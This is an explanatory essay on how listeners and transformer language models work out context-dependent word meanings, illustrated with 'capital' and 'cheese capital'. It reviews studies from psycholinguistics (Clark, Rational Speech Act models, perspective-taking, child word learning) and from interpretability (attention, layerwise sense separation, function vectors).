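Clark doesn't think rules for forming words can replace the list. The linguist Judith Levi proposed that the meanings of new English noun compounds fall under twelve relations, such as "Y that causes X" for "tear gas" and "Y that is for X" for "wine glass". The linguist Pamela Downing recorded a guest being offered "the apple-juice seat", meaning the seat with a glass of apple juice in front of it. Under Levi's relations, this might be classified as a seat located with respect to apple juice, but the guest couldn't work out where to sit from that alone. Similarly, a rule might classify "cheese capital" as a capital "for" cheese, but a listener would still need to decide whether the town makes cheese, sells it or celebrates it.

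New uses can also be hard to notice. The American humorist Erma Bombeck wrote a column about her daughter's search for a roommate, in which possessions stand for the people who own them. "Our electric typewriter got married" makes no sense literally, so the reader notices the new use. But "Stereos are a dime a dozen" makes sense as a remark about record players, although Bombeck meant that people with stereos were easy to find. A reader who invented a new sense only after every established sense had failed would misread this sentence without noticing.

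*The time course of sense creation* contrasts two accounts of how people understand the word "uniforms" when it means uniformed police officers. In the error recovery model, people create a new sense only after they have failed to select an established one. In the concurrent processing model, they try to select and create a sense at the same time. Bombeck's "stereos" example supports the concurrent model, or at least a version of the error recovery model in which people can reject an established sense because it doesn't suit the speaker's topic, even if it makes a sensible sentence.

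Clark and Gerrig (1983), in *Understanding old words with new meanings*, conclude from two experiments that finding a word's meaning can involve creating one rather than selecting it from memory. Clark had already tested phrases like "do a Napoleon" in experiments that he and Murphy describe. Participants read "The photographer asked the man to do a Napoleon for the camera", and most took it to mean tucking a hand inside the coat. They also read "I have always wanted to do a Nancy King to the salad." Nancy King is an invented name, so readers knew nothing about her until the experimenters told them a story. Readers interpreted the phrase as Clark had predicted if the story contained one act that fitted the sentence, and rejected the sentence if the story ruled out any such interpretation.

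The Nancy King result is hard to explain by selection, because no reader had a stored sense for the phrase. It shows that people can build a sense from something they learned minutes earlier. But readers might have found the right act by searching the story for whatever went with salad, without considering what the speaker could expect them to know. Clark's account also predicts that readers should hesitate if two acts in the story fit equally well, because a sensible speaker would have seen the ambiguity too.

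Gerrig and Clark also timed people reading established verbs, as in "She had a special way of spicing omelettes", and new ones, as in "herbing omelettes". An earlier sentence that mentioned seasoning sped up reading of "herbing" more than reading of "spicing". In related experiments, new verbs took at most a fraction of a second longer to understand than comparable established ones. This answers part of Pritchard's worry about speed, since people can evidently work out a meaning very quickly from good clues.

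Memory still affects which sense readers create. *Eponymous verb phrases and ambiguity resolution* first asked readers what phrases such as "do a John Travolta" meant, to find the most common interpretation of each. It then placed the phrases in stories that favoured either that interpretation or a less common one. The common interpretation remained accessible even when the story supported the other. Readers create senses for such phrases, but apparently from whatever comes to mind most easily. An association theorist would describe the choice between the two senses of "bank" in the same way.

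### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's maxims don't specify how strongly a hearer should favour one interpretation over another. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, gave a way to calculate this, which researchers have since developed into a family of models called Rational Speech Act models. In these models, a listener interprets words by considering how a sensible speaker would have chosen them. That speaker chooses words by considering how a listener who takes them literally would understand them.

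The calculation needs a list of possible readings *r*, a list of possible utterances *u*, and a prior probability P(*r*) for each reading, which is how likely that reading is before the speaker says anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of each option is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all the options.

A common version of the model starts with a literal listener, who rules out any reading that the words don't fit:

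L₀(r | u) ∝ T(u, r) × P(r)

T(*u*, *r*) is 1 if the utterance fits the reading and 0 if it doesn't. The speaker then prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the intended reading:

S₁(u | r) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(r | u) − C(u)])

C(*u*) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying a longer phrase. The rationality parameter α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option. With α set to 1 and no costs, the formula reduces to S₁(u | r) ∝ L₀(r | u), so the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to how well it would work. Finally, the pragmatic listener combines this picture of the speaker with the prior:

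L₁(r | u) ∝ S₁(u | r) × P(r)

Suppose a speaker can say "capital" or "cheese capital" and can mean either the government reading or the eminence reading. "Capital" fits both readings, and "cheese capital" fits only eminence. If the two readings are equally likely beforehand, a literal listener who hears "capital" gives each a probability of 0.5, and one who hears "cheese capital" gives eminence a probability of 1. A speaker who means the seat of government can only say "capital", so they say it with probability 1. A speaker who means eminence can say either, and the listener would understand them with probability 0.5 for "capital" and 1 for "cheese capital". If they choose between the two in proportion to these probabilities, they say "capital" with probability 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third.

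When the pragmatic listener hears "capital", the government reading gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the eminence reading gets ⅓ × 0.5, or about 0.17. Dividing 0.5 by the total of 0.67 gives the government reading a probability of 0.75. The word fits both readings equally well, but the listener favours government because a speaker who meant eminence would probably have said "cheese capital".

If the conversation has been about cheese, the prior for eminence might rise to 0.8. A literal listener who hears "capital" then gives the government reading a probability of only 0.2. A speaker who means eminence can now rely on the topic, so they use bare "capital" more often, with probability 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 0.44. For the pragmatic listener, government gets 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and eminence gets 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.36. The probability of the government reading falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.56, or 0.36. The listener now thinks eminence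 is more likely, at 0.64, but this is below the prior of 0.8 based on the topic alone, because the speaker left out a word that would have made that meaning certain.

These results depend on the settings. With equal priors, raising α to 2 increases the probability of the government reading from 0.75 to 0.83, because a more careful speaker who meant eminence would leave out "cheese" less often. Adding a penalty of 0.69 (ln 2) for the extra word would instead lower the probability from 0.75 to 0.67, since the speaker might have left the word out to save effort. Frank and Goodman's original version has a simpler literal listener, who ignores the prior and divides the probability equally among the readings that fit. The result is the same when the priors are equal, but in the cheese conversation the probability becomes 0.43 instead of 0.36.

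Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person saw three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another group of 263 was told a word the speaker had used, such as "blue", and bet on which object it referred to. A third group of 276 also bet on an object, but was told only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Frank and Goodman used the third group's bets, which measured how much each object stood out, as the prior.

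In an array containing a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally noticeable, "blue" fits two objects. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits only one, so the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. Across all the arrays, the correlation between predictions and average bets was 0.98 for the speaker group and 0.99 for the listener group, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some cases were easy because only one object fitted the word, but without the predictions of 0 and 100 per cent, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87. The bets about the unknown word hardly correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19), so how much an object stood out couldn't explain the listeners' choices on its own.

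This is strong evidence that people's judgements follow the pattern Grice described, at least on average, but weaker evidence about how they reach those judgements. The participants could take as long as they liked to place a bet, which listeners in conversation can't do. People may also have learned a shortcut that lets them reach similar answers without imagining a speaker who imagines a listener.

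The model also needs a list of readings before it can assign probabilities to them. This works for "capital", which has a handful of established senses, but not for "teapot" as a verb. If the leg-stroking sense isn't on the list, reasoning about the speaker won't add it. A full account of "Polignied" would have to explain both how the hearer comes up with candidate meanings and how she chooses among them.

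### Whose point of view do listeners start from?

If people rely on common ground, they should disregard things that the speaker can't know about. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) tested this with an upright grid of 16 slots between two people. One of them, the director, was secretly working with the experimenters and told the other, the listener, to move objects from slot to slot. Both could see into most of the slots, but some had a back that blocked the director's view. In one arrangement, the listener saw three candles of different sizes, and the director could see only the larger two. When the director said "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of those two, although the listener could see an even smaller one.

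The experimenters tracked the eye movements of 20 listeners. On average, listeners looked at the hidden slot 1.01 times per trial when it held a possible match, such as the smallest candle, and 0.65 times when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. A possible match also delayed their final look at the correct object by an average of 1.4 seconds. A few very long delays raised that average, and the difference between the medians was 0.7 seconds. In 23 per cent of the trials with a possible match, the listener reached for the hidden object. Listeners corrected themselves in about a quarter of these cases and moved the wrong object in the rest.

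A second experiment tested whether the listeners had forgotten what the director could see. Forty new listeners helped to hide the objects, and the blocked slots stayed in the same place throughout, but the listeners still reached for the hidden object in 20 per cent of the trials. Keysar and colleagues conclude that people sometimes interpret words from their own point of view first, then use common ground to correct the mistake.

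The design may have made the hidden object unusually tempting, because the hidden candle was the smallest in the array and so matched "the small candle" better than the one the director meant. In 2003, Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell published an eye-tracking experiment in which the object known only to the listener was identical to the intended one, so both matched the words equally well. The object only they knew about still distracted listeners, but from the start they were more likely to look at the one both people knew about.

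In the second experiment by Hanna and her colleagues, as described in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025), an experimenter told the speaker the wrong name for an object, and the speaker repeated it. Listeners could then identify the intended object sooner by relying on the speaker's mistaken view instead of what they saw themselves, and their eye movements showed that they did. Hanna and her colleagues concluded that common ground affects comprehension immediately, although listeners can't completely ignore what only they know.

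The two sets of results are compatible if listeners use both points of view at once and give each some weight, as Daphna Heller and colleagues proposed in 2016. The hidden candle would then be a strong candidate because it fits the words so closely, and the identical object would be a weaker one because only the listener knows about it. On this account, common ground can affect an interpretation while listeners are still forming it.

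Barr and colleagues tested the weighting account in a harder situation, where the speaker and listener had conflicting views of the same scene. The speaker looked at symbols on a screen, planned a description such as "the large A" and turned away. One symbol then changed while only the listener was watching. The listener could identify the target on hearing "large" if the letter A was the only symbol that came in two sizes, but had to wait for "A" if another symbol did too. By changing a symbol, the experimenters could make "large" sufficient from the speaker's point of view, the listener's, both or neither.

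If listeners weighted the two views, they should have been fastest when "large" was sufficient from both, slowest when it was sufficient from neither, and in between when the views conflicted. Instead, they identified the target early only when "large" was sufficient from both. In the first experiment, they were slower when the views conflicted than when "large" was sufficient from neither. Keeping track of the change might itself have been distracting, so in a second experiment the views conflicted in every trial. Listeners again identified the target early only when "large" was sufficient from both views. Barr and colleagues suggest that people either suspend this kind of inference when the views conflict or have trouble keeping both in mind.

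Conflicts of this kind sometimes arise outside the laboratory. A visitor who wrongly believes that Lyon is the capital of France may ask for a train to "the capital". A listener who knows about the mistake has to set aside their own belief that the capital is Paris to understand that the visitor means Lyon. This is harder than remembering that a friend can't see a candle, and the results suggest that people may take longer to do it or get it wrong.

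### How children learn what a word refers to

A child who hears a new word doesn't yet know any meanings to choose from. If children linked each word to whatever they were looking at when they heard it, they would make frequent mistakes, because adults often name things that a child isn't looking at. In a 1991 study of 64 infants between 16 and 19 months old, the developmental psychologist Dare Baldwin tested whether infants learn words this way. In one condition, an experimenter looked at the new toy that the infant was already looking at and named it. In the other, she waited until the infant was looking at one toy, then looked at a different one and named it. Later she asked the infant for the toy by name.

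The infants learned the name when the experimenter named the toy they were already looking at. When she looked at the other toy, they showed no tendency to attach the name to their own. In related experiments, Baldwin found that children of about 18 months went further and attached the word to the toy the speaker was looking at. They must have used the speaker's gaze, since they were looking at the wrong toy when they heard the word.

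Baldwin took this as evidence that infants treat a speaker's gaze as a clue to what the speaker is referring to. A sceptic can reply that the infants had learned to connect new words with the place where an adult is looking, and may have had no idea what the adult intended. The experiments don't exclude this possibility, but they do rule out the simplest association theory, in which a child links a word to whatever the child is attending to when hearing it.

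Learning a word and interpreting one may be closely related abilities. Smith, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, combine them in a single model, arguing that children learn literal meanings by inferring what speakers are using the words to do. Eve Clark (2022), in *A gradualist view of word meaning in language acquisition and language use*, questions whether speakers share every detail of a word's meaning. To communicate effectively, both children and adults need enough knowledge of the things the words describe. A child who thinks a capital is any big, important city will get by in most conversations about Paris, and may find "dance capital" easier to understand than an adult who thinks a capital must have a parliament.

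### When association is enough

Some evidence for association comes from how people process ambiguous words. The psychologist David Swinney studied sentences about a man who found several bugs in the corner of his room, where "bugs" can mean insects or listening devices. His results suggested that people briefly access both senses, even when the context favours one, and then select between them. If listeners worked out the speaker's intention from the start, it would be odd for them to think of listening devices when the sentence is about cockroaches.

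Recent experience also changes which sense comes to mind. Rodd, Cai and colleagues (2015) inserted ambiguous words into a radio programme, in sentences that made one meaning clear. Listeners who later met the words without context were more likely to think of that meaning. The effect faded quickly but lasted up to 40 minutes, and it was no weaker when a different speaker said the word. Amateur rowers were more likely to think of the rowing meaning of words such as "feather" if they had rowed that day. Experience with one speaker doesn't show what another speaker means, so these effects look like a general change in how easily a meaning comes to mind.

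Listeners can also work out many meanings from general knowledge, without any information about the particular speaker. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025), a study of how language models handle ambiguity, uses a conversation that mentions a helicopter and a drum before someone asks "Why can it fly?" Anyone who knows that drums don't fly can tell that "it" refers to the helicopter. Similarly, someone who associates phrases like "dance capital" with leading places could arrive at the eminence sense of "the cheese capital of France" without considering who was asking or why. A listener who reasoned as Grice described would arrive at the same sense, so we can't tell from a correct interpretation which method the listener used.

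To separate the two, an experiment has to change the speaker's knowledge or purpose while keeping the words and the topic the same. The candle experiments come close, because "the small candle" refers to a different candle depending on what the director can see. Listeners took the smallest candle, or started to, in about a fifth of the trials. They would have taken it nearly always if they had relied only on how well the words matched the objects in front of them. The experiments also show that this match strongly influences listeners even when they know it leads to the wrong answer.

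New words don't distinguish between the accounts as clearly as Clark supposed. Nobody has a stored sense for "teapot" as a verb, so listeners can't be retrieving one. But a friend who has just heard the story about Max already has teapots and legs in mind, and could work out the right act by association. A better test would give the listener two recent stories about teapots, only one of which the speaker knows. A listener who relied on association would favour the more recent or more vivid story, while one who considered what the speaker could have meant would choose the story the speaker knew.

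The cheese question allows a similar test. Suppose an importer's letter mentions her warehouse and her suppliers, then asks for the cheese capital of France. Both methods lead to the city with the trade fair, and a reader could get there from the letter's many trade words without thinking about the importer. If she adds that she is asking for her retired parents, who want to spend a weekend somewhere pretty, most of the words still point to the trade fair, but a reader who understands whom the answer is for will suggest Poligny.

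## How does a language model represent one word differently in different contexts?

A language model receives the importer's letter as a series of numbers. To treat "capital" differently there than in a question about the French government, it must compute different numbers for the word in each. Older programs used the same numbers for a word wherever it appeared. Language models start the same way but then change the numbers to reflect the surrounding text. Researchers have begun to trace how this happens.

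### One list of numbers per word

The idea of studying meaning through context is older than neural networks. The American linguist Zellig Harris defined a word's distribution as all the environments in which it occurs, and in the 1950s the British linguist J. R. Firth popularised the view that we can know a word by the company it keeps. According to the distributional hypothesis, words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings. "Comté" and "Roquefort" both appear near "rind", "ripen" and "slice", so a program that only counts neighbouring words can group them together.

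A static embedding is a single list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a word in every context. The program word2vec, from 2013, learns such vectors by adjusting them until each word's vector predicts nearby words well, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, you multiply their matching numbers, add up the results to get the dot product, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

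The differences between vectors also carry information. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Tomas Mikolov and three colleagues took the vector for "Paris", subtracted the one for "France" and added the one for "Italy". The closest word, excluding those three, was "Rome". The same method gave "Tokyo" for Japan and "Tallahassee" for Florida, though nobody had given the program a list of capitals. Averaging the difference over ten pairs of words instead of using one pair raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

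But a static embedding has only one vector for all of a word's senses. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, give the example of "current", which can refer to electricity, a bank account or the sea. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, describes a model by Arora and colleagues in which a word's vector is roughly the average of one vector for each sense, weighted by how often the sense occurs. Suppose that "capital" had only two senses, and that 80 per cent of its uses meant a seat of government and 20 per cent a place of eminence. Then:

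v(capital) ≈ 0.8 × v(government) + 0.2 × v(eminence)

If the government vector is (1, 0) and the eminence vector is (0, 1), "capital" gets (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.97 with government and 0.24 with eminence, even in a sentence about Poligny. A program could add the vector for "cheese" to represent the phrase, but addition ignores word order, so "cheese capital" and "capital cheese" would get the same vector.

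### How "cheese" changes "capital"

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each occurrence of a word, a transformer computes a vector that depends on the surrounding text, called a contextual representation.

If each word in "the cheese capital of France" is one token, the model first replaces each word with an identifying number, which it uses only to look up a learned vector in a table. As Svozil notes, token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. The model also takes account of each token's position. Apart from position, "capital" starts with the same vector here as in "the capital of France", so any later difference between the two vectors must come from the context.

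The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately and can add information learned in training. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the vector for "capital" changes a little at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

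For attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. The formula for all tokens at once is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d is how many numbers each query or key contains. QKᵀ is the table of dot products between every query and every key. Dividing these scores by √d keeps them from growing too large when d is large. For each token, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

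In an invented example with d = 4, the query for "capital" might match the keys like this:

| Word | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| cheese | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| capital | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

Suppose the value for "cheese" is (−0.6, 0.9) and the other two values are (0, 0). The output is 0.67 × (−0.6, 0.9), or about (−0.4, 0.6). Adding this to the original (0.8, 0.2) gives (0.4, 0.8). The vector's cosine with government falls from 0.97 to 0.45, and its cosine with eminence rises from 0.24 to 0.89. "The capital of France" doesn't contain "cheese", so there the vector stays at (0.8, 0.2).

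The result depends on the weight as well as the value. If the dot product for "cheese" were 0 instead of 4, its weight would be only 0.21, and "capital" would be at about (0.67, 0.39), still closer to government. Training therefore has to produce a query for "capital" and a key for "cheese" that have a large dot product, and a value for "cheese" that moves "capital" in a useful direction.

Real models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate sets of queries, keys and values working in parallel. A single number in a vector rarely has a clear meaning such as "government", so researchers look for directions in the space of possible vectors, each a particular combination of the numbers. A space with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but Svozil explains that it can hold vastly more that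 are nearly at right angles. The extra directions are useful because a vector for "capital" may need to record that the word is a noun, that the topic is food and that the place is eminent, among other things.

Properties represented in random directions interfere with one another somewhat. If *k* properties of similar strength are present at once in a space of *d* dimensions, the typical error in reading one of them is about √(k/d) of its strength. With ten properties and 1,000 dimensions, the error is about 10 per cent.

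### Words that come later

The table of weights for "capital" leaves out "of" and "France", because most language models that hold conversations read from left to right. Predicting the next token in training would be too easy if they could look ahead. "France" therefore can't affect the vector at "capital". The vector at "France" can draw on "cheese" and "capital", so the model has to combine the parts of the phrase there or at a later token, such as the question mark or the point where the answer begins. (Some transformers, such as BERT, use context from both sides.)

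The difference matters more for the question "What is the capital of France for cheese?" A left-to-right model computes the vector at "capital" before it reaches "cheese", so that vector gives no sign that "capital" here means a place known for something. The model can still answer "Poligny", but only if it works out this sense at a later token. Pavlick (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, compares token positions to registers, the small stores where a computer keeps the values it is working on. The vector at the question mark, for example, could hold the country, the kind of place the question asks for, or a likely answer.

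This makes it hard to say where a model represents a word's meaning. A researcher who examines only the vector at "capital" could wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent the eminence sense.

### Marinated lamb and friendly lamb

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested whether contextual representations separate meanings in the way people do. The lamb is meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the meanings were in 504 pairs of sentences like these, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same sense). In every sentence, the clue to the noun's meaning came just before the noun, where a left-to-right model could use it.

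The models came from the Pythia family. They range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable values), and all learned from the same text. For each pair of sentences, Rivière and Trott measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two vectors for the noun. They then calculated how much of the variation in people's ratings these distances explained, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

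| Predictor of people's ratings | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.15 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.524 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 0.598 |
| Other people's ratings | 0.64 |

The 6.9-billion-parameter model did best, ahead of the larger 12-billion model. Most of the improvement came at fairly small sizes. The 410-million model reached 92 per cent of the 12-billion model's score with about 3 per cent of its parameters. In the larger models, then, the distance between two uses of a word is a good guide to how different their meanings seem to people, although nobody trained the models on people's ratings.

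Rivière and Trott also looked for the attention heads responsible. In the smallest model, one head in the third layer directed an average of 76 per cent of its attention from the noun to the clue. The head might simply have been attending to the previous word, so they inserted a phrase between the clue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". That head then attended mainly to "of", though a second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue despite the inserted phrase, including some that also did so when the clue was a verb or a noun.

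A head can attend to a clue without affecting the result. To test whether the clue-finding heads mattered, Rivière and Trott disabled them by setting the tables that produce their queries and keys to zero, so that they could no longer pick out words by their content. For comparison, they disabled other heads in the same layer. In the smallest model, disabling the clue-finding heads clearly reduced the match with people's ratings. The model kept about 21 percentage points less of its original score than it did when they disabled the comparison heads. In the 410-million-parameter model, the effect was tiny on average and absent in its best layer.

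One explanation is that several heads in the larger model may do the same job, since it has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smallest model. Another is that the heads that attend most reliably to the clue are not the ones that matter most for these sentences. The experiment also doesn't show that the heads deal specifically with ambiguity. They may do the same for "marinated pork", where "pork" has only one meaning. If so, their general function would be to combine a noun with the words that describe it, which would include settling the meaning of an ambiguous noun.

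### How the difference changes from layer to layer

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied homonyms such as "bank", and words whose newer sense grew out of an older one, such as "mouse". They used three models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). The vectors for a word's two meanings did not move further apart in every layer, although that might be expected if context gradually separates the meanings.

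The cosine distance between two uses of a homonym was greatest in the middle layers and then shrank. The figures for GPT-2 are means and the others are medians:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Meanwhile, the models' predictions about the next word grew further apart. Scott and colleagues took the vector from each layer and passed it directly to the model's final step, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. They compared the two sets of predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

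D(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the probabilities of token *i* in the two contexts, and the divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. In GPT-2, it rose from about 2 in the early layers to 11 in the middle layers and 16 in the late layers.

Vectors can become more alike while the predictions based on them become more different. Suppose the first number in a vector represents what two uses of "capital" have in common, and the second is positive for government and negative for eminence. In a middle layer, the vectors might be (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. If later layers increase only the shared part, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the distance falls to 0.02. But suppose the final step scores "parliament" at 5 times the second number and "dairies" at −5 times. If those are the only two options, the first vector gives "parliament"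 a probability above 99.9 per cent, and the second gives "dairies" the same probability.

To test whether the vectors cause the predictions, Scott and colleagues used activation patching. They took a vector computed for one sentence and inserted it at the same place and layer while the model processed the other sentence. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. For homonyms, the overlap was 23 to 34 per cent when they swapped vectors in the early layers, 66 to 79 per cent in the middle layers, and 95 to 97 per cent in the late layers.

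The late figure is unsurprising. A model computes its prediction from the final layer's vector at that position, so swapping the vector in a late layer replaces almost everything the prediction depends on. The rise between the early and middle layers is more informative. After an early swap, later layers can still use the surrounding words to partly undo it. By the middle layers, much of what distinguishes the two predictions is already in the vector.

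A bigger problem is that some of the test sentences put the clue after "bank", as in "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In a left-to-right model, "river" and "money" can't affect the vector at "bank", so any distance between the two vectors comes from the earlier words and the position. The patching experiment has sentences like "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", which are identical up to "bank". Swapping the vectors at "bank" would change nothing, so the effects must come from later tokens or other pairs.

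Position alone doesn't explain the pattern. In a control experiment on Llama, words such as "cat" that only changed places in a reordered sentence had median distances of 0.11 to 0.22, well below those for homonyms. But the homonym sentences also differed more in their earlier words, so the comparison doesn't isolate meaning. In other pairs, the clue to the meaning comes before the word, as in "wireless mouse". Repeating the analysis on those pairs alone would show how much of the pattern is due to meaning.

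Other studies provide some independent support for this pattern. According to Scott and colleagues, Ma and others had already found that the separation between homonyms in Llama and Qwen models rises and then falls across the layers, using a measure that corrects for how all vectors in a layer tend to point in similar directions. Marques and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama 2 in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32. A researcher who looked only at the final layer could therefore underestimate how well a model separates two senses.

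The three models also depended on different layers. When Scott and colleagues set the output of a single early layer to zero, GPT-2 and Qwen lost nearly all the distance between the two uses and nearly all the difference in predictions. Llama kept most of the distance but lost the difference in predictions, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Do different models move words in similar ways?

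Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared models by the relations between their vectors, because each model develops its own coordinates during training and the individual numbers don't correspond. They gave 23 models from six families a word in a neutral frame, "Thinking of the following concept", and then in frames that drew attention to, for example, its sensory properties or a typical situation. The difference between the word's vector in the neutral frame and its vector in another frame showed how that frame changed the word's representation.

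A frame didn't move all words in the same way. The most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation among the movements. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones. These correlations were modest but consistent.

How words moved in one model partly predicted how they moved in another. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of about 1,000 words and predicted how each of these would move in a second model. They averaged the movements of the other words in the second model, giving the most weight to those that had moved like the set-aside word in the first. The predictions were more accurate than those made with shuffled weights, for both the size and the direction of the movement.

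Two words that respond similarly to a change of context in one model therefore tend to do so in other models. In the earlier example, "cheese" moved "capital" by (−0.4, 0.6). Another model would use different numbers, but might also move "capital" in much the same way as "centre" or "headquarters". The experiment didn't test ambiguous words like "capital" in ordinary sentences. It used general frames, and only in English. The models could also agree because developers train them on similar text, and their agreement doesn't show whether people's concepts move in the same way.

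### How models get from a country to its capital

According to Pavlick, a model might complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" in either of two ways. It might have learned that "Warsaw" is likely when "capital" and "Poland" are both nearby, or it might have learned something like a function that takes any country and gives its capital.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence that GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, applies a function that turns a country into its capital. They gave the model one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they converted the vector at the end of the prompt into a word to see how the answer developed. The most likely word was "Poland" for several layers, then changed abruptly to "Warsaw" around layer 19. The change came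 from what the feed-forward network added to the vector at that layer.

They then saved this addition, a vector, and used it on other text. One test text repeated the meaningless sequence "table mug free China", so the model expected "China" next, though nothing in the text concerned capitals. When the researchers inserted the saved vector, the most likely next word became "Beijing". The vector came from a question about Poland but also led the model from China to its capital, much as adding the difference between "Paris" and "France" to "Italy" leads to "Rome" in word2vec.

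The intervention didn't always work so well. Across countries, it raised the correct capital from roughly tenth place to third among the predicted words, but to first place in only 21.3 per cent of cases. It had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, perhaps because those countries rarely appeared with their capitals in the model's training data. Results for capitals were also weaker in a larger model, GPT-J. So GPT-2 Medium has learned something more general than a separate association for each country, but not a function that works for every country.

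*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of a similar intervention in GPT-J, using a vector computed from prompts that pair countries with their capitals. The prompt "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit" doesn't specify a capital, and GPT-J normally continued it with Florence, described as the capital of Tuscany. With the vector added, it continued with Rome.

Models can also take the answer from the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues included the capital in the prompt, the answer appeared without the intermediate step of "Poland". The two methods can give different answers. Pavlick describes prompts which state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Pythia models were more likely to answer from memory if the country was common in their training text, and larger models did so more often overall. If Poligny was rare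 in a model's training text, the model might therefore be more likely to repeat a letter's claim that some other town is the cheese capital.

A more complicated question requires two steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To see how, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a second network that imitates the model but uses 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable topic or idea (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One group of features responded to Texas. Another made a capital more likely as the next word, and together the two groups favoured "Austin".

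Lindsey and colleagues checked this by changing the original model's activity. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It must therefore have been using a representation of the state to find the answer, although they also found evidence of a memorised shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

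This method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are among the successes. It also takes the model's attention weights as given, so it can't explain why attention connects one word with another, which is the first thing a researcher would want to know about "cheese" and "capital".

### Senses, vectors and the cheese capital

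These studies all concern the government sense of "capital", and it isn't clear that the eminence sense works the same way. Merullo and colleagues found their mechanism only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other. It was absent when a country could have several official languages, or an animal could belong to several categories. Each country has one seat of government (with a few exceptions), but France has several towns that could be its cheese capital. A model also has far fewer sentences from which to learn a country's cheese capital.

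Another open question is whether a model keeps something like a dictionary's list of senses. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to convert a small model, SmolLM2, into one that makes every prediction from a mixture of sense vectors, with a fixed number of vectors for each token. The converted model predicted much worse. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average training penalty, rose from 25 to between 196 and 357. A perplexity of 25 is the uncertainty of choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

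In a sample of the model's final vectors, the 32 most important directions captured only 84.9 per cent of the variation, and capturing 95 per cent took 287. A short list of senses therefore leaves out much of what the model uses. But the vectors also carry information about grammar, topic and the likely next word, so we can't conclude from this that the senses lack clear boundaries.

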